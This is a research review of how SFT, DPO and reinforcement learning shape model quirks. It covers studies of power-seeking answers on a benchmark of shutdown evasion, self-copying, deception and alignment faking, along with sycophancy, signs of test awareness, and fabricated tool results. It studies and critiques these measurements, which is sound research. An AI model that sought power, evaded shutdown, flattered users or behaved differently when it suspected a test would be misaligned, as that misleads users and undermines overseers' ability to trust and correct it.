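Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same things to achieve them, such as resources or protection from shutdown. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested whether RLVR makes a model's answers more power-seeking in this sense. They gave 76 tasks from the InstrumentalEval benchmark to Olmo 3 7B Think. The benchmark covers evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, deception, hiding unwanted behaviour and pretending to be aligned. In one task, the model manages a project that is falling behind and must write a progress report for a boss who may replace the model.

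Each of 16 checkpoints answered every task once, with greedy decoding (always choosing the most probable next token) and a limit of 1,024 tokens. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted responses scoring at least 0.5 as power-seeking. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored the same responses. The table covers 12 of the 16 checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Power-seeking answers (%) | 95% interval | Agreement between judges (%) |
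|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 25.0 | 15.8–35.5 | 75.0 |
| DPO | 38.2 | 27.6–48.7 | 64.5 |
| RL step 50 | 38.2 | 27.6–50.0 | 65.8 |
| RL step 100 | 36.8 | 26.3–48.7 | 63.2 |
| RL step 175 | 34.2 | 23.7–44.7 | 65.8 |
| RL step 200 | 46.1 | 34.2–57.9 | 55.3 |
| RL step 275 | 38.2 | 27.6–48.7 | 61.8 |
| RL step 450 | 35.5 | 25.0–46.1 | 64.5 |
| RL step 600 | 31.6 | 22.4–43.4 | 69.7 |
| RL step 800 | 22.4 | 13.2–31.6 | 77.6 |
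| RL step 1,050 | 18.4 | 10.5–27.6 | 80.3 |
| Final | 11.8 | 5.3–19.7 | 88.2 |

Alparslan and colleagues describe a rise during DPO and early reinforcement learning, followed by a decline. GPT-4o's labels clearly show the decline, because the final interval lies entirely below those for DPO and early reinforcement learning. The rise seems to have happened only during DPO. The average rate over the nine RL checkpoints from step 50 to step 450 was 38.0%, almost exactly the rate after DPO, so the peak at step 200 is probably noise. The researchers also fitted two straight lines that meet at step 200, but they placed the join at the observed peak, so the fit isn't separate evidence that the peak is real.

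For Olmo 3 32B Think, they tested only the endpoints and found a fall from 35.5% after SFT to 22.4% in the final model.

The claim that reinforcement learning lowered the rate below its SFT level is less certain. For the 7B model, the abstract gives p-values of 0.015 and 0.03, while the body gives 0.009 and 0.02 for the same two tests. The paper also lists how many items changed label, which allows an exact test. Between SFT and the end of training, 13 items lost the power-seeking label and 3 gained it. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. For the 32B model, 17 items lost the label and 7 gained it, and the equivalent probability is about 6%. The rise during DPO in the 7B model is about as uncertain, with 18 gains, 8 losses and a probability of about 8%.

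### Framing, judges and truncation

Some of the 76 prompts describe the scheming in openly sinister language, so the scores might reflect the model's reaction to tone. To control for this, Alparslan and colleagues labelled 41 prompts as harmful in tone and 35 as neutral. They also marked prompts that serve a social good or present humans as an obstacle. In a regression, these labels explained about 15% of the variation in scores, and the effect of harmful wording changed sign from checkpoint to checkpoint.

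The other control treats an item's 16 scores as a vector. A linear classifier predicts from the vector whether the prompt was harmful or neutral, and the method then removes the direction the classifier used. After four rounds, the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 75% to 51%, but the average scores were still 0.303 at SFT and 0.224 at the end.

Neither control is very informative. Every checkpoint answered the same prompts, so the wording can't produce a change between checkpoints unless the model's reaction to it changed. The second control also left all 16 averages the same to three decimal places, which would happen automatically if the software subtracted each checkpoint's average before removing the direction and added it back afterwards. Separate curves for the harmful and neutral prompts would be a simpler and better check.

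The two judges, GPT-4o and Gemini, are a bigger problem. They agreed on 68.75% of labels on average and on only 55.3% at step 200, which the paper treats as moderate agreement. But in every row of the table, the power-seeking rate and the agreement rate add up to roughly 100%. This would happen if Gemini labelled almost nothing as power-seeking, because the judges would then disagree only on the responses GPT-4o had flagged. The average gap between their scores was 0.303 at SFT and 0.224 at the end, identical to GPT-4o's own averages, as it would be if Gemini had scored everything at zero. Gemini may have applied a much stricter standard, or the software may have misread its scores. In either case, Gemini's scores can't confirm the decline, and the whole curve depends on GPT-4o's.

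The 1,024-token limit could also distort the curve. Olmo 3 Think reasons at length before it answers, so many responses may have been cut off before reaching a decision. If later checkpoints reason for longer, GPT-4o judged less of their plans, and the rate could fall without any change in what the model would eventually do. Truncation could also raise the rate, since unfinished reasoning may contain a bad option that the model was about to reject. The paper reports neither response lengths nor how many responses reached the limit. A researcher could test this by rerunning a few checkpoints with a limit of, say, 32,000 tokens and judging the reasoning and the final answer separately. Cutting those responses back to 1,024 tokens and judging them again would show how much of the decline comes from truncation.

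Even a real decline could have more than one explanation. The language model that scores chat responses in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning may have given sinister answers lower scores. If the power-seeking answers imitate rogue AIs from fiction, their decline could also be a loss of part of the pretrained prior. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a penalty for diverging from a reference model may have contributed, but Olmo 3's reinforcement learning had no such penalty.

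### Quirks from SFT data in Tülu 3

Developers assemble post-training data from separate chunks, each meant to teach one behaviour, but a chunk can also teach accidental associations. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray et al.) introduces TURF, a tool that traces a faulty response back to such an association. A language model lists the features of the response and picks out those that make it faulty. TURF then finds the 1,000 most similar response features in the SFT data and counts which prompt features most often accompany them. For example, Tülu 3 sometimes writes unwanted code when a prompt uses formal vocabulary. In its SFT data, "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset.

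A match like this is only a correlation, so the team also trained models on altered data. Tülu 3 tends to end its solutions to two-part maths problems with "I hope it is correct", a pattern that occurs in over 100,000 of its SFT examples. Models trained on these problems with the phrase removed never used it, which is good evidence of SFT imprint.

To follow a habit across checkpoints, the team measured how much more often it appeared with the trigger in the prompt than without it. For example, they translated short English questions into Malay and compared how often the model gave a short answer in each language. Taking the difference cancels general changes, such as all answers becoming shorter. The same design would improve most other trait curves.

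They tracked three traits across Tülu 3 8B's SFT, DPO and final checkpoints: short answers in Malay and Indonesian, Python code without an introduction, and a particular format for maths solutions when the problem came with an elaborate story. The later stages sometimes strengthened a trait and sometimes weakened it, but generally didn't remove it. They found no simple rule that predicted the changes.

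Tülu 3 learned from a maths dataset to call sympy, a Python library for algebra, but it can't run code, so it makes up the results. Adding LaTeX, a typesetting language, to maths problems raised its use of sympy by 50% and lowered its accuracy. The habit persisted through RLVR on maths, which should have discouraged it because wrong answers received no reward. Perhaps the made-up results were right often enough, or the trigger was too rare in the training prompts.

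A habit that grows during reinforcement learning may therefore have come from SFT data. Before concluding that the reward created it, researchers should check whether the SFT checkpoint already shows it and search the SFT examples for a trigger.

### Agent traces before and after reinforcement learning

OpenThoughts-Agent is an open project for training agents, which are models that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (2026), Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues compared the traces of an 8-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning. A trace is the full record of an attempt at a task, including the model's reasoning, commands and their results. Each version attempted the same 100 software-repair tasks three times.

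After reinforcement learning on short Python programming problems, the model made 31% more tool calls and used 81% more self-correction phrases (1.14 per trace, up from 0.63). It also wrote 53% more text per trace, so self-correction phrases per 1,000 tokens of its own text rose only 18%, from 0.148 to 0.175. Most of the increase per trace came from longer traces, so a curve for any verbal habit should show the rate per token as well as per response.

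The team also trained the same starting model on freelance-style tasks, without changing the rest of the pipeline. Self-correction phrases fell by 59% and tool calls by 8%. Raoof and colleagues conclude that the model learned opposite behaviour from the two data sources. If so, that would be evidence against erosion, which should depend less on the exact task.

However, the researchers must have measured the two runs on different tasks, which may explain some of the contrast. Both runs began from the same checkpoint, yet before reinforcement learning the model used 0.63 self-correction phrases per trace in one comparison and 19.7 in the other. Running both trained models on one set of tasks would fix this problem. Repeating the training would also help, because the team found that benchmark scores varied by about two points between near-identical runs but did not report how much behaviour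 varied.

Late in the first run, average reward fell from about 0.5 to 0.14 while the model's reasoning kept getting longer, until about 80% of attempts ran out of time. So a habit can keep growing while average reward falls, but this doesn't rule out a reward artifact, because longer attempts could still have received more reward than shorter ones on the same task.

### Sycophancy and test awareness

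*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) uses three benchmarks to measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, after each training stage of three open models: Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) measures how often Olmo 3's responses suggest that the model suspects a test. The two studies follow different branches of Olmo 3's post-training, since the sycophancy study ends with the Instruct version and the evaluation awareness study ends with the Think version.

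| Olmo 3 responses that... (%) | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandon a correct answer under pushback (7B) | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Agree with the user's stated opinion (7B) | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Flatter or avoid challenging the user when giving advice (7B) | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Suggest awareness of a test (7B) | 0.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Suggest awareness of a test (32B) | 0.9 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 6.1 |

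Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is largely in place by the end of SFT and that preference training plays a secondary role. The results on giving advice support this well, but on agreeing with opinions, Olmo 3's largest rise came during reinforcement learning. The paper reports that the SFT model reached 85% of the final model's score on this test. However, a neutral model would score 50%, and the SFT model's excess over that baseline was only 68% of the final model's. The benchmark also excludes responses that take no clear side, so part of the rise could come from a change in which responses are counted.

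Sycophancy probably explains only part of the base model's high score under pushback. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, gave models a ready-made verdict on a moral question and then had the user either disagree or make a neutral remark. At the end of its first pretraining stage, Olmo 3 7B abandoned the verdict 46% of the time after the neutral remark. A model that changes its answer this often will look sycophantic in any test without a neutral control.

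In the test-awareness study, the 32B model's rate rose from 3.8% to 6.1% during reinforcement learning. Each figure comes from 3,000 responses, three for each of 1,000 prompts. Even if the three responses to a prompt were perfectly correlated, the increase would be more than twice its standard error. The 7B model's increase over the same stage is too small to distinguish from noise. Nearly all the responses counted here got the judge's lowest non-zero score, so the rate mostly measures weak or ambiguous signs of test awareness.

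Heidari and colleagues also extracted a direction in the model's activations that separates test prompts from ordinary ones. This direction changed considerably between the base model and SFT, but its cosine similarity across the SFT, DPO and Think checkpoints was at least 0.998. In the 32B model, reinforcement learning made the hints more common but barely changed this direction.

### Onset, peak and slope

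Knowing when a trait first appears can rule out later stages of training as its origin. Huang and Cai measured 741 checkpoints from 30 open model lineages, scoring how much more often a model gave up its verdict after disagreement than after a neutral remark. In Olmo 3 7B, that difference rose from 0.24 to 0.59 by step 2,000 of midtraining, when instruction data entered the mix, so SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning can't have created the tendency. The instruction data are the likely cause, but other parts of midtraining were introduced at the same time. In Apertus 8B, the difference stayed low until SFT. The same trait can evidently enter at different stages in different models, so an onset found in one family can't be assumed for another.

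A behaviour that appears early in training may not be the same behaviour by the end. Huang and Cai also recorded which questions made each model give way. For most models with SFT, the base model's pattern explained little of the final pattern, even when both gave way about as often overall. The five Olmo 3 RL-Zero models, which went straight from the base to reinforcement learning, kept much more of it. They scored 0.33 to 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 means that the base's pattern adds nothing. The fully post-trained models scored at most 0.15 on a closely related measure. In this respect SFT and DPO replaced more of the base model's behaviour than reinforcement learning did, which is evidence against blaming reinforcement learning for most of the erosion, at least at the modest scale of these runs.

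A peak followed by a fall shows that more training doesn't always increase a trait. If the model keeps drifting from its base while the trait declines, accumulated erosion can't fully explain the trait. But a single high point in noisy data isn't enough to establish a peak, as step 200 in the power-seeking study illustrates. Sampling that checkpoint and its neighbours again with new prompts would help test whether a suspected peak is real.

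Slopes are hard to compare. A trait at 92% has little room left to grow, and a step at a high learning rate changes the model more than one at a low rate. Converting prevalence p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), helps with the ceiling, and plotting it against measured drift as well as steps helps with the learning rate. (Forecasting a whole curve from its first few steps is a separate problem, which comes up with changes to the reward.)

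The spacing of checkpoints also limits what a slope can show. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) tracked internal features (recurring patterns of activation) at five points in matched SFT and RL runs. The features most specific to the SFT model settled early, while those of the RL model kept changing until late. This suggests sampling checkpoints densely at the start of SFT and throughout RL. The evidence is tentative because the researchers trained a separate feature dictionary for each checkpoint, and they warn that features may not correspond across dictionaries.

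Timing alone doesn't identify the cause of a change, because accuracy, response length and drift from the base model can all change over the same steps. Plotting several unrelated traits together is a better test of erosion, because erosion should change them all at roughly the same time. In Olmo 3 7B Instruct, reinforcement learning raised agreement with opinions by 11.7 points and giving in to pushback by 4.1, while flattery in advice fell by 1.1. This uneven pattern is mild evidence against general erosion, although three related traits are too few for a firm conclusion.

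A curve can also show where to intervene. The last checkpoint before a rise in the trait is a good place to start two further training runs, one with the suspected reward term and one without.

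## Testing whether the base model already shows the quirk

The base model is the first point on a trait curve and the hardest to measure. It doesn't answer as an assistant, so the researcher has to write a document in which comparable text would come next. Any such document supplies something the model might not have written by itself.

### Ways to elicit comparable text

The obvious test is to give the base model the same chat-formatted prompt as the finished model, but this sometimes fails. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that such prompts produced only gibberish from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which couldn't interpret the special markers that separate turns. However, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, gave chat-formatted contest problems to Qwen3-4B-Base, a larger model from the same family, and got usable solutions. It's worth reading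 a few dozen outputs before trusting any measured rate of the quirk, because its absence from gibberish isn't evidence that the base model lacks it.

A plain-text dialogue avoids the markers. The prompt is a script with lines labelled "User:" and "Assistant:", and it stops just after a label so that the model writes that speaker's next line. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) used this format without any added instruction, though its prompts stopped after "User:" because the aim was to simulate people. A test for an assistant's quirk would stop after "Assistant:". That label may lead a base model trained on chatbot transcripts to imitate a chatbot, so a second run with ordinary names as labels is a useful check.

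Example conversations show the base model more, including the format, usual length and tone of a reply. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (Ansari, 2026) studied how models pick a random number between 1 and N. Each base model was given two completed examples, with the answers 4 and 9, before the real question. Ansari chose example ranges that the test didn't use and answers that weren't the base models' most common ones. Examples for testing a verbal quirk need the same care, because examples that contain the quirk will introduce it and tidy examples without it may suppress it. The test should therefore use several sets of examples.

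In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) left examples out of the prompts so that they couldn't influence the base models' reasoning. The base models often wrote badly formatted or nonsensical responses, but with enough attempts they also wrote correct, well-formatted ones.

Examples also fix where the answer starts. A chat model might otherwise open with a pleasantry, so Ansari began each instruction-tuned model's reply with "Answer: " to give it the same starting point. In all 15 pairs of models, the tuned version spread its choices less evenly than the base. Base models chose multiples of 10 about as often as an even spread would predict, while tuned models almost never did. Base models already avoided the endpoints, choosing 1 or N only 0.30 to 0.60 times as often as the average number in between. For tuned models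 that ratio was at most 0.001. Instruction tuning therefore created the avoidance of multiples of 10 but strengthened an existing avoidance of the endpoints, a difference that can only be found by testing the base models too.

Choosing the first word of a base model's reply can greatly change the rest of it. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) tried different openings for the Olmo 3 7B base model's replies to unsafe requests. When the opening was "Okay" followed by a comma, 42.4% of the replies were harmful, compared with 0.2% when it was a full stop, a blank line and then "Okay". Anyone who supplies an opening should therefore try several and report how often the base model produces each one on its own.

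The chat format also affects the finished model. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) asked eight pairs of base and instruct models about themselves and counted two kinds of statement.

| Responses that contain... (%) | Base, plain text | Instruct, plain text | Instruct, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| A disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI" | 12 | 36 | 53 |
| A claim to experience such as "I feel" | 5.5 | 15 | 1 |

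In Maczan's plain-text comparison, post-training nearly tripled claims to experience. It would have seemed to suppress them if Maczan had compared only the base models with the chat-formatted instruct models. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) adds the combination Maczan did not test, the base model in the instruct model's chat format. Testing both models in both formats is a good default.

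### Distress in Gemma, Qwen and OLMo

A longer prefill reveals the most about the quirk, because it can contain the quirk's beginning. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) used prefills to study Google's Gemma models, which sometimes write text that resembles an emotional breakdown. They gave models tasks such as an impossible number puzzle and rejected every answer. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4, scored the strongest negative emotion in each response from 0 to 10. In eight-turn conversations, over 70% of the attempts by Gemma 3 27B scored at least 5, compared with under 1% for models outside the Gemma and Gemini families.

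To compare base and instruct models, the team took 20 distressed responses from Gemma, ten to number puzzles and ten to text questions. They cut the puzzle responses in two places. The early cut came 20 tokens in, while the text was still neutral, and tested whether a model would introduce distress by itself. The onset cut came at the first emotional phrase and tested whether a model would keep expressing distress. For the text questions they used only the onset cut, because an early cut led to very little emotion. Claude then paraphrased each fragment to remove Gemma's style but keep the level of emotion.

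The base and instruct versions of Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5 32B and OLMo 3 32B each wrote 50 continuations of every fragment, and the judge scored only the new text. The three base models behaved similarly, and Gemma's was not unusually prone to distress. On number puzzles, none averaged above 1.5. On text questions, the averages ran from 1.5 for Qwen to 2.3 for OLMo, and 14% of OLMo's continuations scored at least 5, compared with 8% of Gemma's and 5% of Qwen's.

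Post-training then raised distress in Gemma and lowered it in Qwen and OLMo. After the early cut, 6% of the continuations from Gemma's instruct model scored at least 5, compared with 2% for its base model and 0% for the instruct versions of Qwen and OLMo.

The gap between 6% and 2% is uncertain because it comes from only ten puzzle fragments with 50 continuations each, or about 30 distressed continuations against 10. If all 500 continuations were independent, the difference would be more than three standard errors. With a correlation of 0.1 between continuations of the same fragment, 500 continuations carry about as much information as 85 independent ones, and the difference falls to about 1.3 standard errors. The conclusion that post-training amplified distress in Gemma is still credible, because the other prefill conditions show a difference in the same direction and the instruct models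 differ greatly in full conversations.

The result counts against general erosion as the cause of Gemma's distress. All three families went through extensive post-training from similar starting points, but distress increased only in Gemma, which suggests that something specific to its post-training was the cause. The researchers had no intermediate checkpoints for Gemma, so they couldn't tell whether SFT, preference training or reinforcement learning was responsible. Anyone could run the same fragments through the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints of Olmo 3 to find out which stage lowers distress in that model.

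Soligo and colleagues also found that DPO on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated responses cut Gemma's rate of high scores from 35% to 0.3%, while SFT on 650 calm responses didn't help. The DPO result doesn't identify what caused the distress, since a treatment can work without reversing the cause.

The team also tested the repaired model with long prefills, made by cutting extremely distressed responses 200 tokens before the end. The model's continuations still scored at least 5 in 38% of cases, about as often as the base model's. Almost any model will express distress after a prefill that strong, so such continuations are poor evidence of a model's own tendencies.

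### Opening words and borrowed tokens

Zhang and colleagues used short interventions to find out which habits learned in reinforcement learning help. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base using GRPO, with no SFT and a reward that depended only on the final answer. The trained model usually opened with "Alright, I have this problem" and wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for the base model. Its accuracy on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, rose from 10.0% to 19.3%.

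In the main experiment, the researchers gave both models the same unfinished response and compared their most probable next tokens. When the tokens matched, the base model sampled as usual. When they differed, at about 4% of positions, the researchers inserted the trained model's choice. They also tried simpler changes that used no tokens from the trained model after the opening.

| Model or intervention | Accuracy (%) | Share of the RL gain recovered (%) |
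|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0 | 0 |
| Base, starting with "Alright" | 13.2 | 35 |
| Base, starting with "Alright, I" | 11.6 | 17 |
| Base, starting with "Alright", with its own top token wherever the models differ | 14.7 | 51 |
| Base, with about 4% of tokens from the RL model | 18.4 | 90.5 |
| Base, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5 | Below base |
| RL model | 19.3 | 100 |

The 35% is a rough figure. Adding "I" to the opening halved it, and the base model's own accuracy varied between about 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run. The 90.5% is more certain, with a 95% interval from 77% to 109%. Borrowing 4% of tokens affects more than 4% of the response, because the base model continues from each borrowed token. The mixed responses averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and nearly double the base model's 3,248.

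Two similar-looking verbal tics, "Alright" and "Wait", had opposite effects on accuracy. Starting with "Alright" made correct answers more likely, so a reward for correct answers will favour it. That makes it a reward artifact by the definition used here, even though the reward worked as intended. The fixed rule for "Wait" inserted it whenever the base model began a new section straight after a formula, and accuracy fell by more than half. This doesn't prove that "Wait" is useless in the trained model's own outputs, because the trained model puts it in different places.

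Zhang and colleagues also examined 38 correct mixed responses to problems that the base model had never solved in 16 attempts. Opening and pause words were the most noticeable habits that reinforcement learning had changed, but they made up only about 2% of the replacements. Ordinary changes of wording made up 75%.

Wang and colleagues traced the effect of such openings to training data. On the Olmo 3 7B base model, starting responses with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay" raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%. A version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's midtraining data. To test whether that association was the cause, they replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token midtraining mix and trained on it. Starting responses with "Chicken" then gave 37% accuracy, compared with 2.4% after training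 on the unedited mix. They found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B.

Their data also suggest how a quirk can spread without any direct reward. Checking phrases, such as "let me double-check", appeared in 97% of responses that began with the "Okay" opening but only 5% of those that began with "To". In Wang and colleagues' own training run, reinforcement learning raised the probability of the "Okay" opening from 0.14 to 0.65. Suppose that every other opening behaves like "To". The share of responses with a checking phrase would then rise from

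0.14 × 0.97 + 0.86 × 0.05 ≈ 18% to 0.65 × 0.97 + 0.35 × 0.05 ≈ 65%

even if the model's behaviour after each opening didn't change at all. Before looking for a reward that favours a phrase, a researcher should therefore give the base and trained models the same opening and compare how often each uses the phrase afterwards.

### Pass@k and the dispute over large k

A base model may do something so rarely that a few samples miss it. For problem solving, the standard way to detect rare successes is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A problem with p = 1% looks hopeless on a single attempt, but the chance of solving it within 256 attempts is 92%. In practice, researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones and estimate pass@k as

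1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The same formula works for a quirk, with c as the number of samples that show it.

Yue and colleagues found that models trained with RLVR beat their base models on single attempts, but that the base models overtook them when each model had many attempts per problem. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem. They concluded that RLVR makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find, but narrows the range of problems it can solve.

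A model given hundreds of attempts may guess the right number by luck, so the team read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to 25 very hard problems. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the problems, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan et al., 2025) compared models question by question, with up to 16,384 attempts per question on some tasks. ProRL-1.5B-v2, which had unusually long reinforcement learning training, solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. The starting model was one of DeepSeek's SFT-trained distilled models, so the 175 losses are not relative to a true base model.

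Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, instead attribute the narrowing to SFT. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model and applied reinforcement learning directly to its checkpoints, which raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school-level maths problems. Pass@32 fell only when reinforcement learning followed SFT.

But k = 32 may be too small to be conclusive. The Qwen3-4B experiment also skipped SFT, and its trained model's lead disappeared only at k = 256.

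| Pass@k on 120 AIME problems (%) | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 128 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| RL model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| Base with about 4% of tokens from the RL model | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 61.0 | 67.5 |

If Zhang and colleagues had stopped at 32 attempts, they would have seen only an advantage for reinforcement learning.

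Base models commonly catch up in mathematics under standard reinforcement learning recipes, but they don't always. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that on one category of tool-using tasks, the base model was slightly ahead on a single attempt, but the trained model was 4 points ahead at k = 64. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports a training method that raised pass@256 above the base model's.

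Falling coverage at large k is some evidence of erosion, because the model has lost access to things it could once produce. The evidence is limited because these tests cover the kinds of task that reinforcement learning trains, not the wider range of writers in the prior. The mixed model in the table kept nearly all of the accuracy gain and solved about 6 percentage points more of the problems than the RL model at k = 256, so most of the gain evidently doesn't require losing coverage.

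### Inferences from presence and absence

If a quirk appears in the base model under an elicitation that doesn't supply it, reinforcement learning didn't create it. The same goes for useful habits, such as the self-reflection that Liu and colleagues (2025) found in base models. But finding a behavior in the base model doesn't explain why it later grows. Experiments that plant a tendency in the starting model or change the reward address that question more directly.

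It also helps to check whether the two models produce the behaviour in the same way. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B using prompts with matched phrasing. It measured how much individual attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) contributed to agreeing with the user. The strongest heads in late layers had almost identical effects in the two models. The instruct model's ten strongest early heads had an average effect of 0.116, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. So the base model already had part of the mechanism, and post-training strengthened another part.

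Absence is harder to interpret because it only limits how common the quirk can be. If none of n independent samples shows the quirk, the 95% upper bound on its rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

which is 0.3% for 1,000 samples and, as Wu and colleagues calculate, about 0.037% for 8,192.

Even rates that low matter because reinforcement learning uses so many samples. Zhang and colleagues' run generated 128 × 8 = 1,024 responses per step for 460 steps, or about 470,000. A quirk with a base rate of 0.1% has a 37% chance of never appearing in 1,000 test samples, but it would appear about once per training step, giving the reward many examples to amplify. To argue that reinforcement learning created a quirk from nothing, a researcher needs an upper bound on the quirk's base rate that is well below one divided by the number of training responses.

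For short quirks, computing the probability directly is better than sampling. Ansari computed the probability of each number by multiplying the model's next-token probabilities, then adding up the results for the number's common spellings. The same calculation would give the probability, however small, that a base model begins its answer to "Is 3 + 5 = 8?" with "No". It isn't practical for a quirk that can take thousands of forms, such as flattery.

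A model that almost never shows a behaviour unprompted can also show it when given a small cue. After Wang and colleagues removed "okay" from the midtraining mix, the model's probability of writing "Okay" after the full stop and blank line fell from 0.15 to about 5 in 10 million. When they supplied the word, it still triggered careful reasoning. A report that a behaviour is absent therefore has to specify the prompts and openings as well as the number of samples.

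### Assistant text in base models

Even if a base model clearly shows a quirk, the quirk may not come from human writing. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral may have trained on other language models' outputs, and it treats davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, as relatively clean. Maczan's base models said things like "I'm just an AI" in 12% of responses to questions about themselves. They may have reasonably inferred some of this from the questions, but chatbot-written text is a likely source of the wording. Olmo 3's midtraining data deliberately include such text.

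A quirk in a base model may be another model's reward artifact. If a chatbot learns a quirk from a faulty reward and its transcripts reach the web, the next generation of base models can learn the quirk during pretraining. This is a slower version of the loop that OpenAI described for goblins. Reinforcement learning might then amplify the quirk, and a researcher who found it in the base model could wrongly attribute it to human authors.

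Contamination also makes erosion harder to measure. If the base model already writes like an assistant, a finished model can stay close to it and still be far from ordinary human writing. A small KL divergence from a contaminated base is therefore weak evidence that the human part of the prior has survived.

With Olmo 3, researchers can search the training data for the quirk and test base checkpoints from before midtraining. Wang and colleagues found that the "Okay" opening improved accuracy even before midtraining, so the reasoning traces added in midtraining can't be its only source. For models without published data, the best available comparison is an older base model, but it will be less capable, and some quirks may need capabilities it lacks. The cleanest test is to pretrain two small models on the same text, adding chatbot transcripts to only one, and look for the quirk in both.

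## Changing the starting model while the reward stays fixed

A researcher can investigate why a quirk grew during reinforcement learning by repeating the training from several starting models with the same reward, prompts, algorithm and number of steps. If the trained models behave differently, and repeated runs rule out chance, the starting models must account for the difference.

Researchers can change the starting model by choosing one from another family, by pretraining on a different mixture of text, or by fine-tuning a model to plant or suppress one tendency. Switching families is easy, but two families differ in so many ways that researchers can rarely tell which difference caused the result. Pretraining from scratch gives full control over the data but takes so much compute that most experiments are limited to small models. Fine-tuning takes little compute and can target a single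 phrase, but it may change other behaviors too. A control model should therefore receive the same amount of fine-tuning on similar text without the tendency.

### Prevalence and odds

Even if the outcome depends on the starting model, the reward may still have caused the quirk to grow, because the two work together. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives the relationship for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. In the ideal solution, the probability of each response is its starting probability multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. For a behaviour that each response either shows or doesn't, the change in prevalence works out as

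p′ − p = p(1 − p)(w₁ − w₀) / [p w₁ + (1 − p) w₀]

where p is the prevalence before training, p′ is the prevalence afterwards, and w₁ and w₀ are the average weights of responses with and without the behaviour.

Suppose w₁ is twice w₀. A behaviour that starts at 50% rises to 67%, one that starts at 1% rises to about 2%, and one that the model never shows stays at zero. The percentage-point gains differ greatly, but the odds, p/(1 − p), double in both of the first two cases, so odds are the fairer way to compare starting models. If the odds grow by very different factors from one model to another, either the behaviour earns more reward in some models than in others, or training is still far from the ideal solution, as it often is in practice because it uses a limited number of samples.

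### Pretraining mixtures

In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on known mixtures of mathematical text. The mixtures included worked solutions in three recognisable formats. TinyGSM solutions are Python functions with a fixed name, OpenMathInstruct1 solutions put code between special tags, and OpenMathInstruct2 solutions are ordinary prose. They then trained each model on school-level maths problems with PPO, the reinforcement-learning method from which GRPO developed. The reward was 1 for a correct answer in any format and 0 otherwise.

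With the usual weak KL penalty, each model settled on a single format, often within its first pass through the problems.

| Parameters | Worked solutions in pretraining | Format that took over |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | All three sets | TinyGSM |
| 150 million | TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | TinyGSM |
| 150 million | TinyGSM and eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 |
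| 1 billion | TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | OpenMathInstruct1 |
| 1 billion | All three sets | Prose |

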